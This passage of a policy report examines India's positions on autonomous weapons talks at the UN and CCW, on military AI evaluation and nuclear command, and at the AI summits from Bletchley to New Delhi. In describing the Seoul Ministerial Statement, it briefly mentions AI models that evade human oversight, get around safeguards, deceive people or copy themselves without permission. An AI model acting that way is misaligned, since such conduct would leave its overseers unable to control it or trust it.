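India's definition has the advantage of excluding automatic weapons that few governments want to give up. Warships, for example, have used automatic air-defence guns to shoot down incoming missiles for decades, because people react too slowly. A definition that covered every automatic weapon would lose the support of the states that own them. But India's exclusions are much broader than they need to be to keep that support. They would also exempt weapons that search for targets over a wide area for a long time, where civilians are much more likely to be in danger.

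### How India has voted at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show governments' positions. The vote totals below come from the First Committee, which considers disarmament resolutions before they go to the full Assembly.

| Year | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstained | India |
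|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
| 2025 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2026 | A move to negotiations under the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not among the five against |

In 2023, only Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia joined India in voting no. By 2025, India was voting with the majority, and the United States had joined the opponents. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for their efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. It abstained on one introductory paragraph because it considered human rights law outside the committee's remit.

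The shift probably reflects changes in the resolutions more than a change in the Indian government's views. The 2023 and 2024 resolutions opened a second process in New York, where decisions don't need consensus, and India has consistently objected to parallel processes. The 2025 resolution put more emphasis on the work in Geneva.

The 2026 resolution went further by calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. India isn't on that list, so it didn't openly oppose negotiations, but that doesn't show that it supported them. An abstention would have been consistent with what its ambassador had said in Geneva the month before, while a vote in favour would have gone further.

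### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The group's final week began on 31 August 2026 with states pressing for a treaty. Brazil read a statement on behalf of 39 members of the convention, which said the latest draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. The 39 included France, Germany and Pakistan but not India, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Algeria made a similar argument on behalf of the African members.

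The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of war applies to it, and call for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. They also cover reducing risks throughout a weapon's life and holding people accountable.

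The description in the December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), is broader than India's, but both include the same three functions. The draft covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that the chair had restored "identify" after leaving it out of an earlier version, and that critics feared this would narrow the scope. A state might claim that its weapon fell outside the definition because a person had specified what kind of target it should look for. The chair tried to prevent this by adding that setting the parameters of a target does not take a system out of the definition.

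Before the group adopted the final version, the chair put several understandings on the record, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that what a system "is capable of" doing matters, not the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. He also said that people planning an attack determine the target themselves if they pick out a particular enemy formation, but that a weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it a category and let it decide which objects to attack.

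On this reading, the radar-hunting munition is a lethal autonomous weapon because it can operate without a person and "radars in this valley" is a category. The reading does not retain India's focus on weapons designed for use against humans. Even under the earlier December draft, using a weapon against objects would not have excluded it from the definition.

India nevertheless joined the consensus. Doing so committed it to little, because the elements are not binding and the group forwarded them "without prejudice" to later discussions. Turkey said before adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

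Supporters of a treaty had given up more. At a preparatory meeting the next week, Austria complained about the deletion of important paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which would have helped investigators work out why a weapon had attacked the wrong target. It also thought the language on prohibitions had become weaker.

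Some campaigners held India partly responsible. Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, named India alongside the United States and Russia among the opponents, according to the exam-coaching site Civilsdaily. This secondhand report is weak evidence of what India did in the negotiations. India's published position gave it reasons to welcome a weaker text, but doesn't show that it asked for any particular deletion.

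### India's request, and the November outcome

At the preparatory meeting, India's ambassador called the elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the coming review conference to endorse them. India wanted the group to have enough time to continue deliberating, and states to use the forum to compare how they were applying the elements at home. It warned against "parallel mandates" and asked that the conference decide on any future work by consensus.

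India's call for further "deliberations" put it at odds with many other delegations. Austria said that another deliberative mandate would not settle the outstanding issues, and Brazil called a simple continuation unacceptable. South Africa, like India, did not want the talks moved elsewhere, but it wanted a negotiating mandate. Preferring the CCW is therefore not in itself a reason to put off negotiations. India's position was closer to that of the United States, which asked for a multi-year mandate and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia went further than India, saying it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

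Before the conference, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee proposed negotiating for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had suggested finishing in 2027.

The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. A clear majority had backed a protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Overnight, "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

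News reports differed on how bad this was. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), published in The New Indian Express, described a path towards an international agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed that the deal left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

The result suits India's September position fairly well, because the work stays in the CCW, every step needs consensus, and nobody has promised a treaty. But "elaborate an instrument" is a little more definite than the continued deliberation India had asked for. Løvold, whose newsletter Lex International publishes, blames Russia and the United States for the outcome and doesn't mention India. With Russia refusing the word "negotiate", a state with milder doubts had no need to object in public, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether India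 would have accepted a stronger mandate.

### The summits on responsible military AI

Armed forces use AI not only in autonomous weapons but also to sort surveillance footage, predict when engines will fail and suggest targets to human commanders. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) on these wider uses. Each summit produced a voluntary document, and India endorsed none of them.

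| Summit | Document | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 governments, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 governments present, without the United States or China |

The contents of the documents do not easily explain why India did not endorse them. They call for human responsibility, respect for the law of war and careful testing, all of which India supports in its own statements, and endorsing them would have created no legal duties. A more likely explanation is that India did not want to adopt texts drafted outside the UN by a small group of mostly Western-aligned hosts, but that is an inference from its general preference for UN forums. By 2026 India's position also stood out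 less, because most of the governments at the summit had withheld their endorsement too.

India has been more active inside the UN. At a UN session on military AI in June 2026, its representative said that human accountability must remain central, NDTV reported. He also wanted discussions of autonomous weapons to respect "operational realities" and national jurisdictions, and said that concerns about unequal access and participation deserved careful thought. India held an event in Geneva the same day to present its framework for judging military AI.

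### How the armed forces judge an AI system

General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, launched the *Evaluating Trustworthy AI* framework in October 2024. It gives developers and evaluators in the defence sector a common set of criteria under five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

For example, an evaluator testing the robustness of a program that searches drone video for enemy vehicles would check whether it works in fog and dust as well as in clear weather. To test security, the evaluator might see whether a pattern painted on a truck's roof could fool the program. Transparency would mean that an analyst could find out why the program flagged a vehicle. A fairness check could show whether it mistook civilian vehicles for military ones more often in some regions than in others.

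This is more specific than anything MeitY asks of civilian developers, and it concerns a system's behaviour before the armed forces rely on it. Defence buyers can refuse a product that fails, which gives the criteria some force even without a statute. But the framework mainly covers whether a system works properly. A weapon could be reliable, secure and transparent yet still attack people without anyone's approval. Human control is not one of the five principles, although Indian diplomats affirm it separately.

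India offers the framework as a basis for international discussion. India (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February 2026 that the framework's principles could help states "appropriately regulate" military AI. That would fit India's working paper, in which each state sets its own standards and shares them with others. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust the standards if India published test results or examples of systems that had failed, but India would be reluctant to reveal its weapons' weaknesses to Pakistan or China.

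### Nuclear decisions

In the same speech, which News On AIR (2026) attributes to the foreign secretary, the foreign ministry's top official, India acknowledged that using AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions". It said humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

India's pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If an AI system misread sensor data and reported incoming missiles, a prime minister could believe the report and order a launch without breaking the pledge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a wider commitment, to keep humans in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. India's wording is closer to what the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

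India's nuclear doctrine reduces the danger somewhat. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders should have less reason to act on a warning before other evidence confirms an attack. India has also long campaigned against keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert. But the short missile flight times between India and Pakistan leave little time to check a false alarm, and Pakistan has not made a no-first-use pledge.

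On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. India did not vote for it, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. India's later pledge shows that it accepts at least part of the resolution's principle. States with nuclear weapons tend to dislike outside scrutiny of their command systems, which may explain why India preferred to make its own statement.

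### Why India holds this position

India has publicly argued that greater precision could reduce civilian deaths and that the technology is changing quickly. Its most frequent argument is about development. In a statement to the expert group, India said that emerging technologies could reduce poverty, particularly in developing countries, and that states should avoid stigmatising these technologies.

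The concern about development has some basis, since the camera software that guides a drone to a tank can also guide one over a wheat field, and export controls on such software could hurt farmers. But a weapons treaty need not restrict civilian uses. India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stockpile and destroyed it by 2009. The convention's inspections and some trade controls placed a real but bearable burden on India's chemical industry, which kept growing.

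India has been less explicit about its security. Its ambassador said in September 2026 that states "inhabit different security realities", but didn't name any neighbour. Analysts usually take such remarks to refer to Pakistan and China. India has fought wars with both and has disputed borders with them. India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones in four days of fighting that ended on 10 May 2025, six days before the date on the working paper. The fighting shows that drones were already part of India's defence, but its timing doesn't show that it shaped the paper, much of which repeats older arguments.

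The paper's call to hold governments accountable for "aiding and abetting terrorism" is easier to connect with Pakistan, which India has accused of this for decades. Yet Pakistan supports a treaty, and India has not explained why a rule that bound both countries would leave India worse off. India may doubt that Pakistan would comply. Compliance would be hard to verify, because the difference between a munition that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting that leaves no trace in the wreckage.

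Explaining its 2025 votes, India said it supported the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, but pointed to the defence needs of states "with long borders" and the lack of effective alternatives. The same reasoning could apply to autonomous sensors and weapons in the Himalayas, where keeping soldiers at high altitude is expensive and dangerous, but India has not made that argument for autonomous weapons in its working paper or its September statement.

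India may also have a commercial motive. Indian companies now make loitering munitions, and the government wants to more than double arms exports by 2029. A definition of autonomous weapons that excluded uncrewed vehicles would protect those sales. This too is an inference, because India's public arguments about industry concern peaceful technology.

Many Indian strategists distrust treaties that preserve the advantages of the countries that developed a weapon first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and India, which first tested in 1974, has refused to join. On this view, the United States and China could develop autonomous weapons and then support rules that stopped others from catching up. The comparison with the nuclear treaty works best for a treaty that let existing owners keep their weapons. A ban that applied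 equally to everyone would take most from the countries with the most advanced systems, which may be one reason why the United States and Russia resist it. India's own proposal to exempt weapons already in use would favour states that have them.

India supports binding arms control in other areas. In the February 2026 speech, it backed a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons and another to prevent an arms race in space. On space, it said voluntary measures "cannot substitute a legally binding instrument". For autonomous weapons, it has offered voluntary safeguards and national rules, but it has not explained why these should be enough there when they are not enough for space.

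### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty say that autonomous weapons are already in use before there are rules to govern them. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from an international coalition of campaign groups, cites their deployment in Ukraine and reports that 130 countries favour a binding instrument. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for one and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

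Their main legal argument is that national implementation, which India prefers, could produce conflicting rules. Existing law requires armies to spare civilians, but it doesn't specify how long a weapon may search without supervision or how well its operator must be able to predict what it will attack. If each government decides these questions itself, one army may routinely use a munition that another considers illegal. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches". India's plan for states to compare their practices might reveal such differences, but it would not resolve them.

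India says that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines threatens human dignity, so any framework should regulate weapons designed for use against people. Sri Lanka and Stop Killer Robots start from the same ethical concern but want to prohibit those weapons. They think a person should not die because a sensor matched her to a pattern, even if the machine is accurate. India's claim that precision could save lives doesn't answer this objection, though someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths may still find India's argument more persuasive.

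Singapore argued in September that a premature treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop these weapons. Campaigners reply that a treaty can change behaviour even among states that don't join. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was negotiated outside the CCW after consensus talks there had produced weaker rules. India has never joined the ban, but it maintains a moratorium on exporting such mines and attends the treaty's meetings as an observer. Pressure from the wider campaign may have contributed to this, though India could also have had its own reasons.

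After the November conference, supporters might try the same approach again or use a procedure in the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, although some of them might not support a route designed to avoid the consensus rule. India's warning about parallel mandates suggests that it would object. The conference would be open to all states, so India could attend and argue for its definition, but it could no longer block the decision to start.

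## What has India signed at the AI summits, and what did it change as host?

India has endorsed a non-binding joint text at each of the four global AI summits held since 2023. The first two texts contain specific warnings about the most capable models. The fourth, which India put forward as host in February 2026, doesn't contain the word "risk". India had less to do with this change than the timing suggests, because it had been asking for much of the 2026 text's content since 2023, and by 2026 the United States had turned against global rules on AI.

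### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, mainly to discuss frontier models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including India, China and the United States.

These governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model does something its developers did not want. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. India still has no law that puts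 this responsibility into effect.

The Bletchley Declaration also supports "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, lets countries classify risks according to national circumstances, and favours helping developing countries build AI capacity. India could have signed for any of these reasons, so its signature doesn't show how worried it was about catastrophe.

ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, called AI "the next big opportunity" in his speech. He also said governments had learnt over the previous 10 to 15 years that letting innovation get ahead of regulation led to toxicity and misinformation on social media. He wanted platforms to answer for harm to their users, and a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape the technology. The next day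 he said that AI should be guided by "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms", according to India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023).

Chandrasekhar was also due to join a session on the misuse of frontier models, including for biological and cyber attacks, so India did not avoid the summit's main subject. But his reported remarks were about the harms of social media, and within a week MeitY sent platforms its first advisory on deepfakes. His warning about innovation getting ahead of regulation is hard to reconcile with the principle of "Innovation over Restraint", which MeitY adopted two years later.

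### The Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi

Six weeks after Bletchley, India hosted ministers from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that runs joint AI projects with outside experts. Chandrasekhar said 29 members took part and adopted the New Delhi Declaration unanimously, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023).

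GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists these risks: misinformation, unemployment, a lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values. The ministers acknowledged the Bletchley Declaration as a step towards cooperation but did not repeat its language on catastrophic harm or control.

They gave much more space to access. They recognised a need for "equitable access to resources". They also supported India's plan, as chair for 2024, to back projects that would share computing power, data sets, software and testing facilities, and they made sustainable agriculture a priority. India was therefore using its role as host to promote access more than two years before the New Delhi summit.

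When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi again in July 2024, they expanded their list of risks to include malicious uses, discrimination by biased systems, harm to children, environmental damage and widening digital divides (GPAI, 2024). They also merged the partnership with the AI work of the OECD, whose AI principles GPAI already followed. India does not belong to the OECD, so it had an interest in the promise that all members would take part on an equal footing. The merged body admits new members and sets its priorities by consensus, which gives India a say it would not have had in the OECD alone.

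### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced three texts, and India joined only one. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, reproduces all three.

| Text | Who agreed to it | India |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | No |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science, annexed to the Declaration | The same leaders | No |
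| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Yes |

The leaders' group was small and mostly made up of rich countries. Many other governments that had been at Bletchley were also missing, and India was in the middle of a general election, so its absence doesn't show that it rejected the leaders' texts. But India had no part in the annex, in which the leaders praised the new AI safety institutes and set out their ambition for an international network on safety science. India announced its own institute eight months later.

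The Ministerial Statement contains the most specific language on loss of control that India has endorsed at any summit. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to "evade human oversight". Their examples included getting around safeguards, deceiving people, and "autonomous replication", in which a model copies itself to other computers without permission. They also warned that models could help people outside government to make chemical or biological weapons.

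The ministers promised to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. India's 2025 Guidelines set no such threshold, so their language is weaker than what India had accepted abroad in 2024.

Two smaller passages in the Ministerial Statement are closer to India's later priorities. The ministers wanted to help start-ups, universities and individuals get access to AI resources. They also said safety tests should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. In 2026, India based a commitment for companies on that second idea.

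### Paris, February 2025

Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with French President Emmanuel Macron and announced that India would host the next one (Embassy of India in Paris, *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

He opened his speech by saying that an AI app can explain a medical report in simple language, but if asked to draw a person writing with their left hand, it will probably draw a right-handed one, because most people in its training data are right-handed. He used this example to show that AI could be both useful and biased. In the text published by the Prime Minister's Office of India, he called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would address risks and build trust. He then said governance also included innovation and "access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money were most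 lacking.

Modi named cybersecurity, disinformation, deepfakes and job losses as concerns. Near the end, he mentioned that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans. He replied that only humans held the key to their shared future and that this responsibility should guide them, but he didn't explain how people would stay in control of more intelligent machines.

Business Standard (2025) reports that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris summit's final statement, which called for a human-centric and ethical approach to AI and for help to developing countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The agenda had thus moved away from frontier risks before India took over as host. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), published after the New Delhi summit, reports that the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had dismissed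 "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

### A much larger summit

The New Delhi summit, which India called the AI Impact Summit, opened on 16 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country. Brookings described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and put attendance at about 300,000.

India organised the agenda around three "sutras": people, planet and progress. These are separate from the seven sutras of the 2025 Guidelines. Under them, India set up seven working groups, which it called chakras, and more than 100 countries took part. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists their subjects:

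1. Human capital
2. Inclusion for social empowerment
3. Safe and trusted AI
4. Science
5. Resilience, innovation and efficiency
6. Democratising AI resources
7. AI for economic development and social good

One of the seven groups preparing for the summit, the third, dealt with safety. Its task was to build trusted AI through transparency, accountability and "shared safeguards for innovation". By contrast, frontier safety had been the main purpose of the Bletchley summit.

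### Modi's principles for AI

On 19 February Modi presented five principles whose initials spell *manav*, the Hindi word for human. In the speech, which narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026) reproduces, he explained each briefly:

- Moral and ethical systems: AI should follow ethical guidelines.
- Accountable governance: rules should be transparent and oversight robust.
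- National sovereignty: whoever the data belongs to should have the right to it.
- Accessible and inclusive: AI should multiply people's abilities and not become a monopoly.
- Valid and legitimate: AI should be lawful and verifiable.

The third principle could mean that citizens control their own records or that the state controls data about its citizens. The government's explanation is closer to the second meaning. The Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026) describes sovereignty as securing critical data sets, building more computing capacity in India and developing Indian models. It places "Trust, Safety, and Legality" under the fifth principle, where its main examples of danger are deepfakes and other synthetic media.

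Modi compared AI with nuclear power, which had brought both destruction and benefits, to argue that AI needed the right direction. He did not use the comparison to propose anything like nuclear inspections. He also said that people should give AI an open sky but keep command in their own hands, as a driver does with satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. This analogy works for a chatbot that gives advice. It is less reassuring for an AI agent that carries out many steps by itself, because its operator may learn what it has done only after it finishes.

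Modi's most distinctive argument about safety was that AI developers should share their code. He said some countries and companies treated AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, but India believed that millions of young people could make it better and safer if the code was open. The argument has some merit, since outside researchers can examine an open model closely and an Indian university can adapt it to a language its makers ignored. But Modi did not mention that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, or that a criminal can remove its safeguards. Two months later, his finance minister was warning banks about Claude Mythos, even though its developer had restricted access to it.

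Modi also called for authenticity labels on digital content, like nutrition labels on food, and for AI that is safe for children. He ended by saying that some people see fear in AI and others see good fortune, and that India sees good fortune.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The Declaration has seven themes that closely follow the working groups. Each theme comes with at least one voluntary initiative (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

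| Theme | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | A charter to promote access to basic AI resources |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Secure and Trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
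| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human Capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure |

Governments promised very little in the Declaration. They "take note" of most of the initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without endorsing its contents. A country could sign the Declaration without ever using any of the initiatives.

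In a short passage on security and trust, governments describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They add that a better understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important, but they don't say what those aspects are.

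The words "safe", "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the Declaration. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching theme in the Declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The two words overlap, but a system that attackers can't easily break into or manipulate can still be unsafe, for example if a medical chatbot that nobody has hacked gives dangerous advice. "Secure" may have been easier for Washington to accept, since the United States had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but this is only a guess. American guidance to federal agencies also asks for AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

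The Trusted AI Commons is the most practical item for safety. A health ministry in Kenya could take a bias test from the collection, translate it and run it on a diagnostic tool before buying the tool. The collection's usefulness will depend on what countries contribute and who maintains it. It would do little about a dangerous frontier model unless someone added tests for dangerous abilities.

Governments had agreed on nearly all the wording before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that member states received on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version. Yet India released the Declaration late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than many people expected (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India probably used the extra time to collect endorsements.

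### Why the number of endorsers varies

On 21 February the Declaration had 88 endorsers, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026), though the headline in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) refers to 88 countries.

Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91, the figure in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU, which matches that total if it left out the other organisation, a UN agency called the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The foreign ministry's list has 90 countries and the two organisations, 92 entries in all, so one more country had evidently joined by the time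 the ministry compiled it.

The countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration include rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, as well as Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Twelve African countries endorsed it, compared with three at Bletchley. Nigeria and Turkey, which had joined the Bletchley text, are not on the New Delhi list, and neither are Pakistan and South Africa. The list does not include reasons for their absence.

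### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw, the IT minister, also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. There may have been more, since Vaishnaw called 12 executives to the stage.

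There are two commitments. Vaishnaw seemed to read out four, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that he repeated himself.

The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. If a company reported that Indian users were using its chatbot for a growing share of routine accounting work, the labour ministry could offer retraining before firms stopped hiring junior accountants. But these figures would show which tasks people gave to AI, not who lost a job as a result. The companies would also decide how to sort and summarise the data.

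The second commitment is to improve the testing of AI systems across languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), companies will work with governments and local organisations to develop data sets, benchmarks and expertise for languages developers have neglected.

This could improve safety as well as access, since safeguards that work in English can fail in such languages. A company would find that weakness if it tested whether its model refused harmful requests in Santali or Maithili, but not if it tested only whether the model answered questions accurately. Vaishnaw described the aim as making AI work "effectively" across languages, which would allow either kind of test.

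The New Delhi commitments differ greatly from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments companies made at Seoul in 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises the Seoul commitments as three frontier safety outcomes. Companies agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks, set limits on acceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. More organisations signed up later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

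Vaishnaw did not mention the Seoul commitments in his announcement, and neither of the promises he described deals with dangerous abilities. The Seoul commitments still applied to the five American companies, which had all signed them, so those companies now had two sets of promises on different subjects. The four Indian companies were not among the original Seoul signatories. India could have asked them to accept the safety commitments in New Delhi, where they shared a stage with companies that had already done so.

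The effect of the commitments since February is hard to judge because Vaishnaw announced no deadline, no common format for reporting and no body to check the results. Some signatories were also already doing similar work. Anthropic had been publishing statistics on the use of its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a benchmark of questions about Indian culture in 12 languages that November. Publishing more would fulfil these companies' promises, but they might have done it anyway.

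### Four terms in the declarations and speeches

The table traces four ideas through the declarations India joined and Modi's two summit speeches. The speeches show what India wanted to emphasise, but no other government endorsed them.

| Text | Catastrophic or serious harm | Loss of control | Access | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", in the paragraph on frontier AI | "Issues of control", twice | Only "accessibility", in a list of uses; separate support for bridging the digital divide | Absent; "national circumstances" twice |
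| GPAI declaration, December 2023 | Absent | Absent | "Equitable access" to AI resources | Absent |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks", in the safety section and the plans for future work | Models that "evade human oversight", in the safety section | Access to AI resources, in the innovation section | Absent |
| GPAI declaration, July 2024 | Absent; lists malicious uses | Absent | Absent as a word; mentions digital divides | Absent |
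| Modi in Paris, 2025 | Absent | Mentions worries about machines more intelligent than humans | "Access to all", as part of governance | Absent |
| Modi in New Delhi, 2026 | Mentions the destruction caused by nuclear power | Humans should keep command | One of his five principles | One of his five principles |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Absent | Absent | In the preamble and most of the themes | "Respecting national sovereignty", once, in the preamble |

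The demand for access predates the 2026 New Delhi summit. It appears in the GPAI text of December 2023 and in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which also warns of severe risks. The new element in New Delhi was sovereignty, which Modi made a principle and the Declaration mentions in a single phrase.

Warnings about catastrophic harm and loss of control appear only in the texts from the first two summits, which Britain hosted or co-chaired. Neither of the GPAI declarations agreed in New Delhi includes them, although many of the same governments signed. The choice of host clearly affects what governments write down, but they may also have left frontier risks out of the GPAI texts because the Bletchley and Seoul meetings were already dealing with them. That reason doesn't explain why the 2026 Declaration omits the warnings, since it came from the same series of summits as the Bletchley and Seoul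 texts.

### Was safety pushed aside?

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects did not reach the official outcome. The wording of the Declaration supports him. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Nidhi Singh describes the shift more neutrally, as a move "toward diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes".

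Some events during the week did address safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, presented the latest International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and reviews the evidence on advanced AI. Several groups held sessions on how to test models that had become too capable for existing benchmarks. Stuart Russell, another leading computer scientist and a frequent critic of the industry, told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

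Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, defended the summit's size as a deliberate effort to democratise the event and give more people access to leading thinkers, Brookings reported. That argument can be extended to safety. People who use a model in Hausa or Nepali are likely to notice failures that a laboratory in California misses, and governments that have never discussed AI safety will be slow to respond to an accident. A future agreement on dangerous models would also need the support of many countries that were not at Bletchley.

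These are good reasons to invite more countries, but they don't justify leaving safety out of the text those countries sign. A government that first joined the process in New Delhi endorsed a document that doesn't describe what might go wrong. The benefits will come only if later summits, or the tools in the Trusted AI Commons, give the new participants something to do about safety. Wider participation could make this harder, since 90 countries will have more trouble agreeing on specific dangers than 28 would.

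### The American refusal

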